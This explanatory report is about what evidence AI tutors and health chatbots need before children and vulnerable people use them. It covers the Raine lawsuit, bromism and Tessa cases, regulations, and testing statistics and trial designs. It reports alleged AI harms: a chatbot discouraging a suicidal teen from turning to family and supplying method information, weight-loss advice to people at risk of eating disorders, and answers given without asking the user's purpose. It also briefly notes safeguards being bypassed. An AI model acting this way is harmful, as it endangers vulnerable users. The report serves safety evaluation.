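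Adam's parents say in their complaint that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He later discussed his hobbies and university plans, then his anxiety, and by the new year he was asking about suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help with a note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the conversations continued anyway.

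They blame ChatGPT's memory and its warm, agreeable manner for drawing him in. This failure of fit is unusual because they don't say that ChatGPT knew too little about him. On their account, the software used what he had told it to sound closer to him but not to protect him, even though the records and danger signs a careful assistant would need were already there.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the court. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that the complaint quoted his chats out of context. It also argued that he had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and broken OpenAI's terms, which require a parent's consent for users under 18. No court had ruled on the claims at that point.

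Some of these accounts are compatible, since a system could point a boy to a crisis line 100 times and still write something dangerous on another occasion. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and by October it reported over 95% reliability in its own tests of long conversations.

Complete transcripts can establish what ChatGPT wrote to Adam and in what order, which is much stronger evidence than the fact that he used it. The World Health Organization's figures imply about nine suicides a year for every 100,000 people worldwide. At that rate, there would be roughly 70,000 suicides a year among 800 million ChatGPT users even if the software did no harm. Even complete transcripts can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, and a court's verdict on OpenAI's responsibility wouldn't reveal how many other users are at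 risk.

### Bromide in place of salt

A medical case report has a different strength, because doctors examined the patient. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him for his own safety.

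A man told his doctors that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt for three months with sodium bromide he bought online. He had bromism, a form of poisoning that was common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide. His blood had about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered in hospital over about three weeks.

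The bromide poisoning is established, but the evidence for ChatGPT's part in it is the man's own account, because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. That makes his account plausible, though he could have received a different reply if he worded his question differently or asked on another day. He may also have read a correct statement about cleaning or chemistry and applied it to his diet.

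ChatGPT allegedly answered without asking what the man meant to do, the same failure the Oxford trial found on a larger scale. Asking why he wanted to replace chloride might have been enough to prevent the harm. OpenAI told reporters that its terms say the service isn't meant for treating health conditions or replacing professional advice. That response is less convincing now that OpenAI has launched its own health product. The model the doctors tried is long obsolete, so their result doesn't show what ChatGPT would answer today.

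Success stories have the same limits. OpenAI's January report describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family blamed tiredness. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, a reading confirmed the danger, and the mother went to hospital and largely recovered her sight. The case shows that an assistant can help someone get urgent care. Comparing it with the bromism case can't show whether ChatGPT does more good than harm, because OpenAI and a medical journal each chose which case to publish.

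### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people worried about eating and body image. In spring 2023, NEDA announced it would close its human helpline, which drew much more attention to the chatbot. At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted screenshots in which Tessa advised her to lose weight by cutting calories and weighing herself regularly. NEDA first disputed her account, then took Tessa offline within about a day.

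Tessa's advice closely resembled the general weight-loss tips that were risky for the invented 17-year-old recovering from anorexia. The service existed for people at risk of that illness, so the advice was unsuitable for the whole group. The service could have avoided the danger without a profile, medical records or a memory of the individual user.

NEDA and Cass, the company that ran Tessa, disagreed about how this happened. Researchers had designed Tessa with fixed, scripted replies, and in a randomised trial with 700 women at risk, that version had reduced concerns about weight and shape. Cass told NPR that it had added a generative AI feature in a 2022 upgrade, and that its contract allowed this. NEDA said it hadn't approved the change. If NEDA is right, it was relying on a trial of software that its users were no longer getting.

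Maxwell was testing Tessa and didn't follow its advice, so her screenshots show a dangerous reply but no injury. NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without the organisation seeing anything similar. That isn't enough to calculate a rate of dangerous replies, because nobody has reported how many of those people asked about losing weight, how many used Tessa after the upgrade, or whether anyone was reading the replies.

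## What evidence should come before use by children and vulnerable people

Mandatory testing after every upgrade might have caught Tessa's weight-loss advice before it reached anyone at risk of an eating disorder. England's guidance for AI products used in schools now calls for such testing. But none of the main rules in Europe or the United States requires developers of general chatbots to prove that their products help children or patients.

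### What the rules require now

| Rules | What a developer has to show | Do they cover a general chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in education | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | Probably not, unless the maker offers it for assessing students or steering their learning |
| England's standards for AI in schools | Safety testing, and evidence for any claims | Only when a supplier provides it for education |
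| US rules for medical devices | Safety and benefit | No, unless the maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness |
| US policy on wellness products | Nothing before sale | A general chatbot can avoid device rules in a similar way |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* lists education among the areas affected. The AI Act's high-risk uses include software that evaluates what students have learned, even if the results are only used to steer their learning. That description fits a tutor with a learner model much better than a chatbot that answers whatever a pupil asks. A company could meet these duties by documenting its tutor carefully, even if children learn nothing from it.

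Under England's standards, set out in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), suppliers should test products with a realistic range of users, test new versions before release and support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". They should also publish a child-development impact plan with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. But the standards don't specify how large a benefit must be or what kind of study should measure it, so a supplier could offer a small survey as evidence.

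Under the standards, a tutor should show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt, and pupils should need a teacher's approval, or at least some extra effort, to switch to a mode that gives answers more freely. Deleting "@study" from a message, which was enough to get around ChatGPT's Study Hours, would take too little effort to meet this standard. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new standards. The standards are guidance for school suppliers, so they don't cover a pupil using her own ChatGPT account at home.

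Under the standards, a tutor used by the girl who hasn't eaten since yesterday should detect her distress, direct her to human help and, if necessary, alert the school's safeguarding lead. But under the same standards, developers should avoid prompts that draw out personal disclosures, so a cautious developer might stop the tutor from asking why she hasn't eaten. The standards should allow a brief safety question.

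American law requires the most evidence, but only for medical devices. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease is a device, and its maker generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device, according to FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists relaxation and managing stress as examples of wellness claims. An app that teaches breathing exercises would therefore be a device if its maker sold it as a treatment for an anxiety disorder, but probably not if the maker sold the same exercises as help with stress.

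Most mental health apps on sale are wellness products that the FDA hasn't reviewed, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025). MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI but none with generative AI, and that commercial chatbots were outside its remit. The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August, sets no requirements. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy could take months or years.

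California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors to take breaks. Operators don't have to prove that these safeguards work or that the chatbot benefits anyone. The law covers a general chatbot only if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A stricter Illinois law from 2025 bars companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, but it may not cover a general chatbot that isn't advertised as therapy.

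### What the FDA's advisers wanted

In November 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records support for trials that use better comparisons than a waiting list, exclude few patients, and measure outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, a depression symptom questionnaire, such as daily functioning. The advisers also wanted developers to measure how often the software missed a safety problem, and to have clinicians supervise its use at first.

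The advisers were much more worried about selling the chatbot without a prescription, especially if it also diagnosed people who had never seen a doctor. To diagnose depression, a clinician has to rule out other illnesses and judge the risk of suicide, and they thought current AI couldn't do this reliably. For patients aged 21 or under, they wanted continuous supervision by clinicians and large trials run by specialists in children's mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that developers should design such devices separately for each age group.

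The meeting didn't cover general chatbots, although several speakers pointed out that people already use them for therapy. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research nonprofit, criticized the distinction between wellness and treatment because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that existing rules address the main risks of such products. Zuckerman's objection is hard to answer for a product that anyone can open at any hour, because users can tell it about a crisis even if it is labeled a wellness product.

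### What "no harm seen" proves

A developer that has tested an assistant without seeing any harm has shown less than it may seem. Suppose each case has the same small probability p of serious harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

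| Cases without the event | Rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 98 patients, as in the AMIE study | 3.1%, or 1 in 33 |
| 3,617 messages, as in the Eedi trial | 0.083%, or about 1 in 1,200 |
| 30,000 cases | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The Eedi figure is too optimistic, because the messages weren't independent. LearnLM wrote all of them for at most 74 students. If a harmful message is likely only when the student is, say, very anxious, 50 messages to a calm student provide little more evidence than one. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of cases:

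effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of messages per student, about 49, and ρ measures how similar the risks are across one student's messages, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the 3,617 messages are equivalent to about 625 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 0.48%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 74, and the limit is about 4%.

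A low rate of harmful messages can also mean a high rate of harm per child. A pupil who received 2,000 messages over a school year, each with a 0.083% chance of being harmful, would get one or two harmful messages on average.

Ruling out a harmful event rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent cases with no harmful events, or about 47,000 with one. If 1 in 10,000 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day got a dangerous answer, that would still be 4,000 people a day.

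The sample also has to include the people at risk. If 5% of the 30,000 cases involve vulnerable users, finding no harmful events in those 1,500 cases is still consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 500 for that group. This upper limit holds only if reviewers notice every harmful event, and it doubles if they catch only half.

Some harms, such as suicide, also happen without the assistant, so counting them isn't enough to show whether it contributed. At the worldwide suicide rate of about nine deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would expect about one death in a year-long trial of 10,000 people even if the assistant had no effect. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, they would need to follow roughly 260,000 people in each group for a year. Trials before release therefore have to measure more common warning signs, such as suicidal thoughts and missed referrals,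 and developers have to keep looking for rare harms after release.

### A staged programme

Testing should begin where finding a failure does the least harm. A fault that affects one case in 20 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 60 cases, so testing should catch it before any child encounters it. Finding rarer faults takes more cases, and it is reasonable to expose more people only after the common faults are fixed.

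| Stage | Who is exposed | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on written profiles | Nobody | Dangerous advice for a foreseeable kind of user |
| Supervised use | A small group, with a professional reading every message | Supervisors keep catching dangerous messages |
| Randomised trial | Hundreds or thousands, with staff on call | Worse unassisted or clinical results |
| Analysis of vulnerable subgroups | Enough vulnerable people to give a clear answer | Harm to one group, even if the average improves |
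| Monitoring after release | All users | More serious failures than a limit set in advance |

Tests on written profiles should use the finished product, with its standing instructions, memory and filters. Evaluators should use context-aware scoring and have clinicians or teachers check a sample of the scores. In some cases, they should also withhold an important fact to see whether the assistant asks for it. At the FDA's meeting, researchers from MIT proposed that developers give outsiders technical access for tests of this kind, including simulated crises. A bad score is enough reason to keep the product away from children, even though these tests can't establish that anyone benefits from it.

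Supervised use tests the assistant on messages that no evaluator would think to write. It can start before the assistant's output reaches any user. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists "shadow deployment", in which software processes real patients' information but its output doesn't affect their care, among the methods the FDA is considering. A professional can then approve each message before the user sees it, as tutors did in the Eedi trial, and later read messages only after they are sent. The developer should record every correction, because corrections show what will reach users when nobody is checking.

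Supervision works only if there are enough supervisors. Chase Chick, who runs a mental health app with a licensed counsellor on call, told the FDA's advisers that rules should require enough professionals for the number of users. If a company plans to release a product without professional supervision, it should also test the product with staff intervening only in emergencies, because routine corrections would make the results depend on the staff as well as the software.

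Randomised trials come next because supervisors can't tell whether a conversation that looks helpful actually helps. A tutor should improve unassisted performance, and a health assistant should improve symptoms, decisions or daily life. The main comparison should be with what people would otherwise get, such as ordinary lessons, usual care or a general chatbot. Testing a claim about personalisation also requires a group that uses the system with personalisation turned off. The FDA's advisers wanted independent investigators to run the trials, which would address a weakness in several trials so far.

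Trials should measure delayed outcomes. A student may do well on Friday's test with methods she has forgotten by the summer, and a patient may feel better for eight weeks while putting off treatment he needs. Researchers could assess both at the end of the trial and again six months later, after a period without the assistant. If a tutor raised the student's first score but lowered her second, the early gain would not show that she had become more capable.

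An average can also hide harm to vulnerable users, so researchers should choose the important subgroups in advance and recruit enough people from each. To estimate an effect on test scores to within 0.1 SD, a trial needs about 1,500 children in the subgroup (4 × (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 1,540). Adjusting for earlier scores could roughly halve that number, while assigning whole classes instead of individual children would increase it. If only one pupil in ten belongs to the subgroup, a trial that recruits from the general population would need about 15,000 children. Recruiting extra children from the subgroup would cost much less.

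Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued at the meeting that children shouldn't use autonomous therapy software until trials have shown that it is safe and effective for adults. Testing on adults first makes sense for a treatment they can use too, but it doesn't work for a primary school reading tutor. Testing a tutor might instead begin with supervised sessions at school, where a teacher can step in.

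Before seeing any data from the product's release, the company should decide how many failures would make it pause the product. Suppose it accepts at most one serious failure in every 10,000 conversations and has reviewers read a random sample of 50,000. At that rate, they would find five on average and ten or more only about 3% of the time, so the company could reasonably pause the product at ten. It should pause immediately after some single failures, such as giving a suicidal child a method of suicide. The sample has to be random because users may never report advice that they don't recognise as dangerous.

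Some products need only part of the programme. The FDA's discussion paper grades software by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A spelling tutor that a teacher uses with the whole class could probably go to a trial after brief supervised use, but a therapy chatbot for fourteen-year-olds should have to pass every stage.

### Dependence, attachment and the word "I"

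Most trials of tutors and health assistants haven't measured whether people become too dependent on them. England's standards treat such dependence as a risk to children's development. Products should record how often pupils ask the software to do their thinking, how long they use it and how much personal information they share. The school's safeguarding lead should hear about patterns such as repeated greetings, reluctance to end sessions or signs of emotional dependence.

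These are reasonable things to record, but they haven't yet been shown to measure harm. For example, a sudden increase in night-time use counts as a possible sign of a crisis, but it may also mean that a pupil has a test the next morning. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's advisers that people often ignore frequent alerts. Before schools rely on such alerts, researchers should find out how many of the flagged pupils are struggling and how many struggling pupils the alerts miss.

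The standards also restrict how a product presents itself, to prevent attachment. Except in short, clearly marked roleplay, a tutor shouldn't have a human name, suggest that it has feelings or use phrases such as "I think". The Eedi trial took place before these additions, and LearnLM appeared in it under a human name. Some of the best British evidence on AI tutoring therefore comes from a tutor presented in a way the government now discourages, and nobody knows whether the results would be the same without the name.

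Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, question whether it matters if a tutor says "I". In one study they discuss, a chatbot seemed no more humanlike or trustworthy when it used "I" than when it used "The system", though adding a voice made it seem more human. In another study, people who used a more expressive voice had no worse wellbeing than people who used text. How much they used the chatbot and how they perceived it mattered more.

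Both studies involved adults, and a nine-year-old may understand "I" differently. The link with heavy use may also reflect loneliness that predated the chatbot. Henkel helped build Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, so he has experience of the problem but also a stake in the rules. His team focused on keeping conversations on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult. Those precautions seem likely to matter more than avoiding "I", but a developer can easily do both. The danger is that a company removes "I", keeps a warm voice that encourages children to stay, and considers the problem solved.

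An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign children to the same tutor with or without "I", and with or without a voice, for a school term. They would need to measure several things besides how human the tutor seems:

- whether children ask teachers, parents and friends for help more or less often
- whether they would tell the tutor something serious that they wouldn't tell a person
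- how well they work, and how upset they are, when the tutor is unavailable for two weeks

Similar measures would suit health assistants, with visits to a doctor in place of help from a teacher. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful. Jacobson, the senior Therabot researcher, told the FDA's advisers that some bond is expected in therapy and should support the treatment instead of becoming companionship. But Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients who wanted more contact with people and whose relationships with AI tools undermined that aim. A trial should therefore measure changes in a person's other relationships as well as the strength of their feelings about the chatbot.

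Younger children need separate studies. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* warns that AI toys can misread emotions and leave a child without comfort from either the toy or an adult. Companies already sell these toys as friends and learning companions, although researchers have barely studied their effects on early development.

### The case against waiting

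Gathering this evidence takes time, and people who could benefit may go without help in the meantime. The FDA (2025) told its advisers that the United States has a mental health crisis and too few professionals to treat it. The advisers agreed that a good chatbot could help people in rural areas and shorten waiting lists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for the evidence, but it is right that delay can hurt patients.

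Many people already use general chatbots for their mental health. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users had done so. If regulators hold back a carefully designed therapy chatbot for three years, some of these people will keep using products that weren't designed for therapy. Strict rules for specialised products could also encourage companies to sell vaguer wellness apps backed by less evidence.

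Another objection is that AI develops so quickly that a developer may replace the model several times before a two-year trial produces results. Zuckerman, who wants strict trials, told the advisers that evaluating a constantly changing system is nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency.

Whether a trial is worth waiting for depends on how likely the product is to help and how long it will be used. Suppose a chatbot would either prevent 200 serious relapses a year among its users or cause 300, and a one-year trial would show which. Let p be the probability that it helps. If the company releases it immediately and nobody learns whether it helps, the expected net number of relapses prevented over five years is 5 × (200p − 300(1 − p)). If the company waits a year and releases it only if it helps, the expected number is 4 × 200p. Waiting is better if p is below 0.88. If the product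 will be used for only two years, waiting is better only if p is below 0.75.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that short-lived models weaken the case for a long trial. It also shows that even a company that is 80% sure its chatbot helps should test it first if it expects to keep it for five years.

### Faster trials and tests after updates

Researchers can reduce the harm from waiting by combining a trial with a gradual release. In a stepped-wedge trial, everyone eventually gets the product, and the order is random. With 40 schools, ten could start each term, and researchers could compare schools that have started with those still waiting. If there aren't enough devices or trained teachers for everyone to start at once, the trial adds no delay. Patricia Areán, a psychologist who advised the FDA's committee on trials, recommended designs that simultaneously test whether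 a treatment works and how well it performs in ordinary care.

Trials can be quick if they measure an outcome that changes quickly. The trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers are scarce, randomly assigned classrooms and took about three months. Researchers can then measure long-term outcomes during a limited release. A shortage of teachers is a reason to run such trials sooner rather than skip them, because poorer children would otherwise be the first to use untested products. The FDA's advisers had a similar worry about health care, that underserved patients would get bots while others get human care.

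The FDA is trying a compromise for some health products. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected companies can offer a device before authorisation, as part of clinician-supervised treatment, while they collect data on patient outcomes. The conditions treated include depression and anxiety, and one participant, Limbic, provides therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients aren't eligible, and the agency expects to take about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine.

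The FDA's pilot is a sensible way to gather evidence, but it has weaknesses. Companies can ask the agency not to enforce its usual rules on informed consent and ethics review, although Hogan Lovells, a law firm, says patients must give "enhanced consent" to using a device in the pilot. The FDA suggests that companies submit information such as performance goals and a statistical plan, but it doesn't suggest a comparison group. Without one, a company could mistake ordinary recovery for a benefit of its product.

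Retesting can deal with much of the problem of changing models. After a small update, such as better wording in a reply, a company can rerun the profile tests, including private cases that its developers haven't seen, and compare the new version with the old one in an A/B test instead of repeating a two-year trial. The FDA already accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a company sets out in advance what it may change in a device and how it will test each change. The company would need a new full trial only if an update changed something the original result depended on, such as replacing scripted advice with generated replies, or if the quicker tests showed worse results.

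The FDA's discussion paper seeks comment on whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has considered this trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. It could be reasonable for an assistant whose failures are mild and easy to detect, but it would not be for a child's therapy chatbot, because the worst failures may be rare, hidden and irreversible.

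Regulators can't hold back products that people already use, such as ChatGPT, until a trial is finished. They could still require the company to pass profile tests for foreseeable users, monitor random samples of conversations and retest after updates, however it labels the product. Researchers could also use general chatbots as the comparison in trials of specialised ones. If a therapy chatbot does no better than the free general chatbot its patients would otherwise use, delaying its release would not leave those patients worse off.
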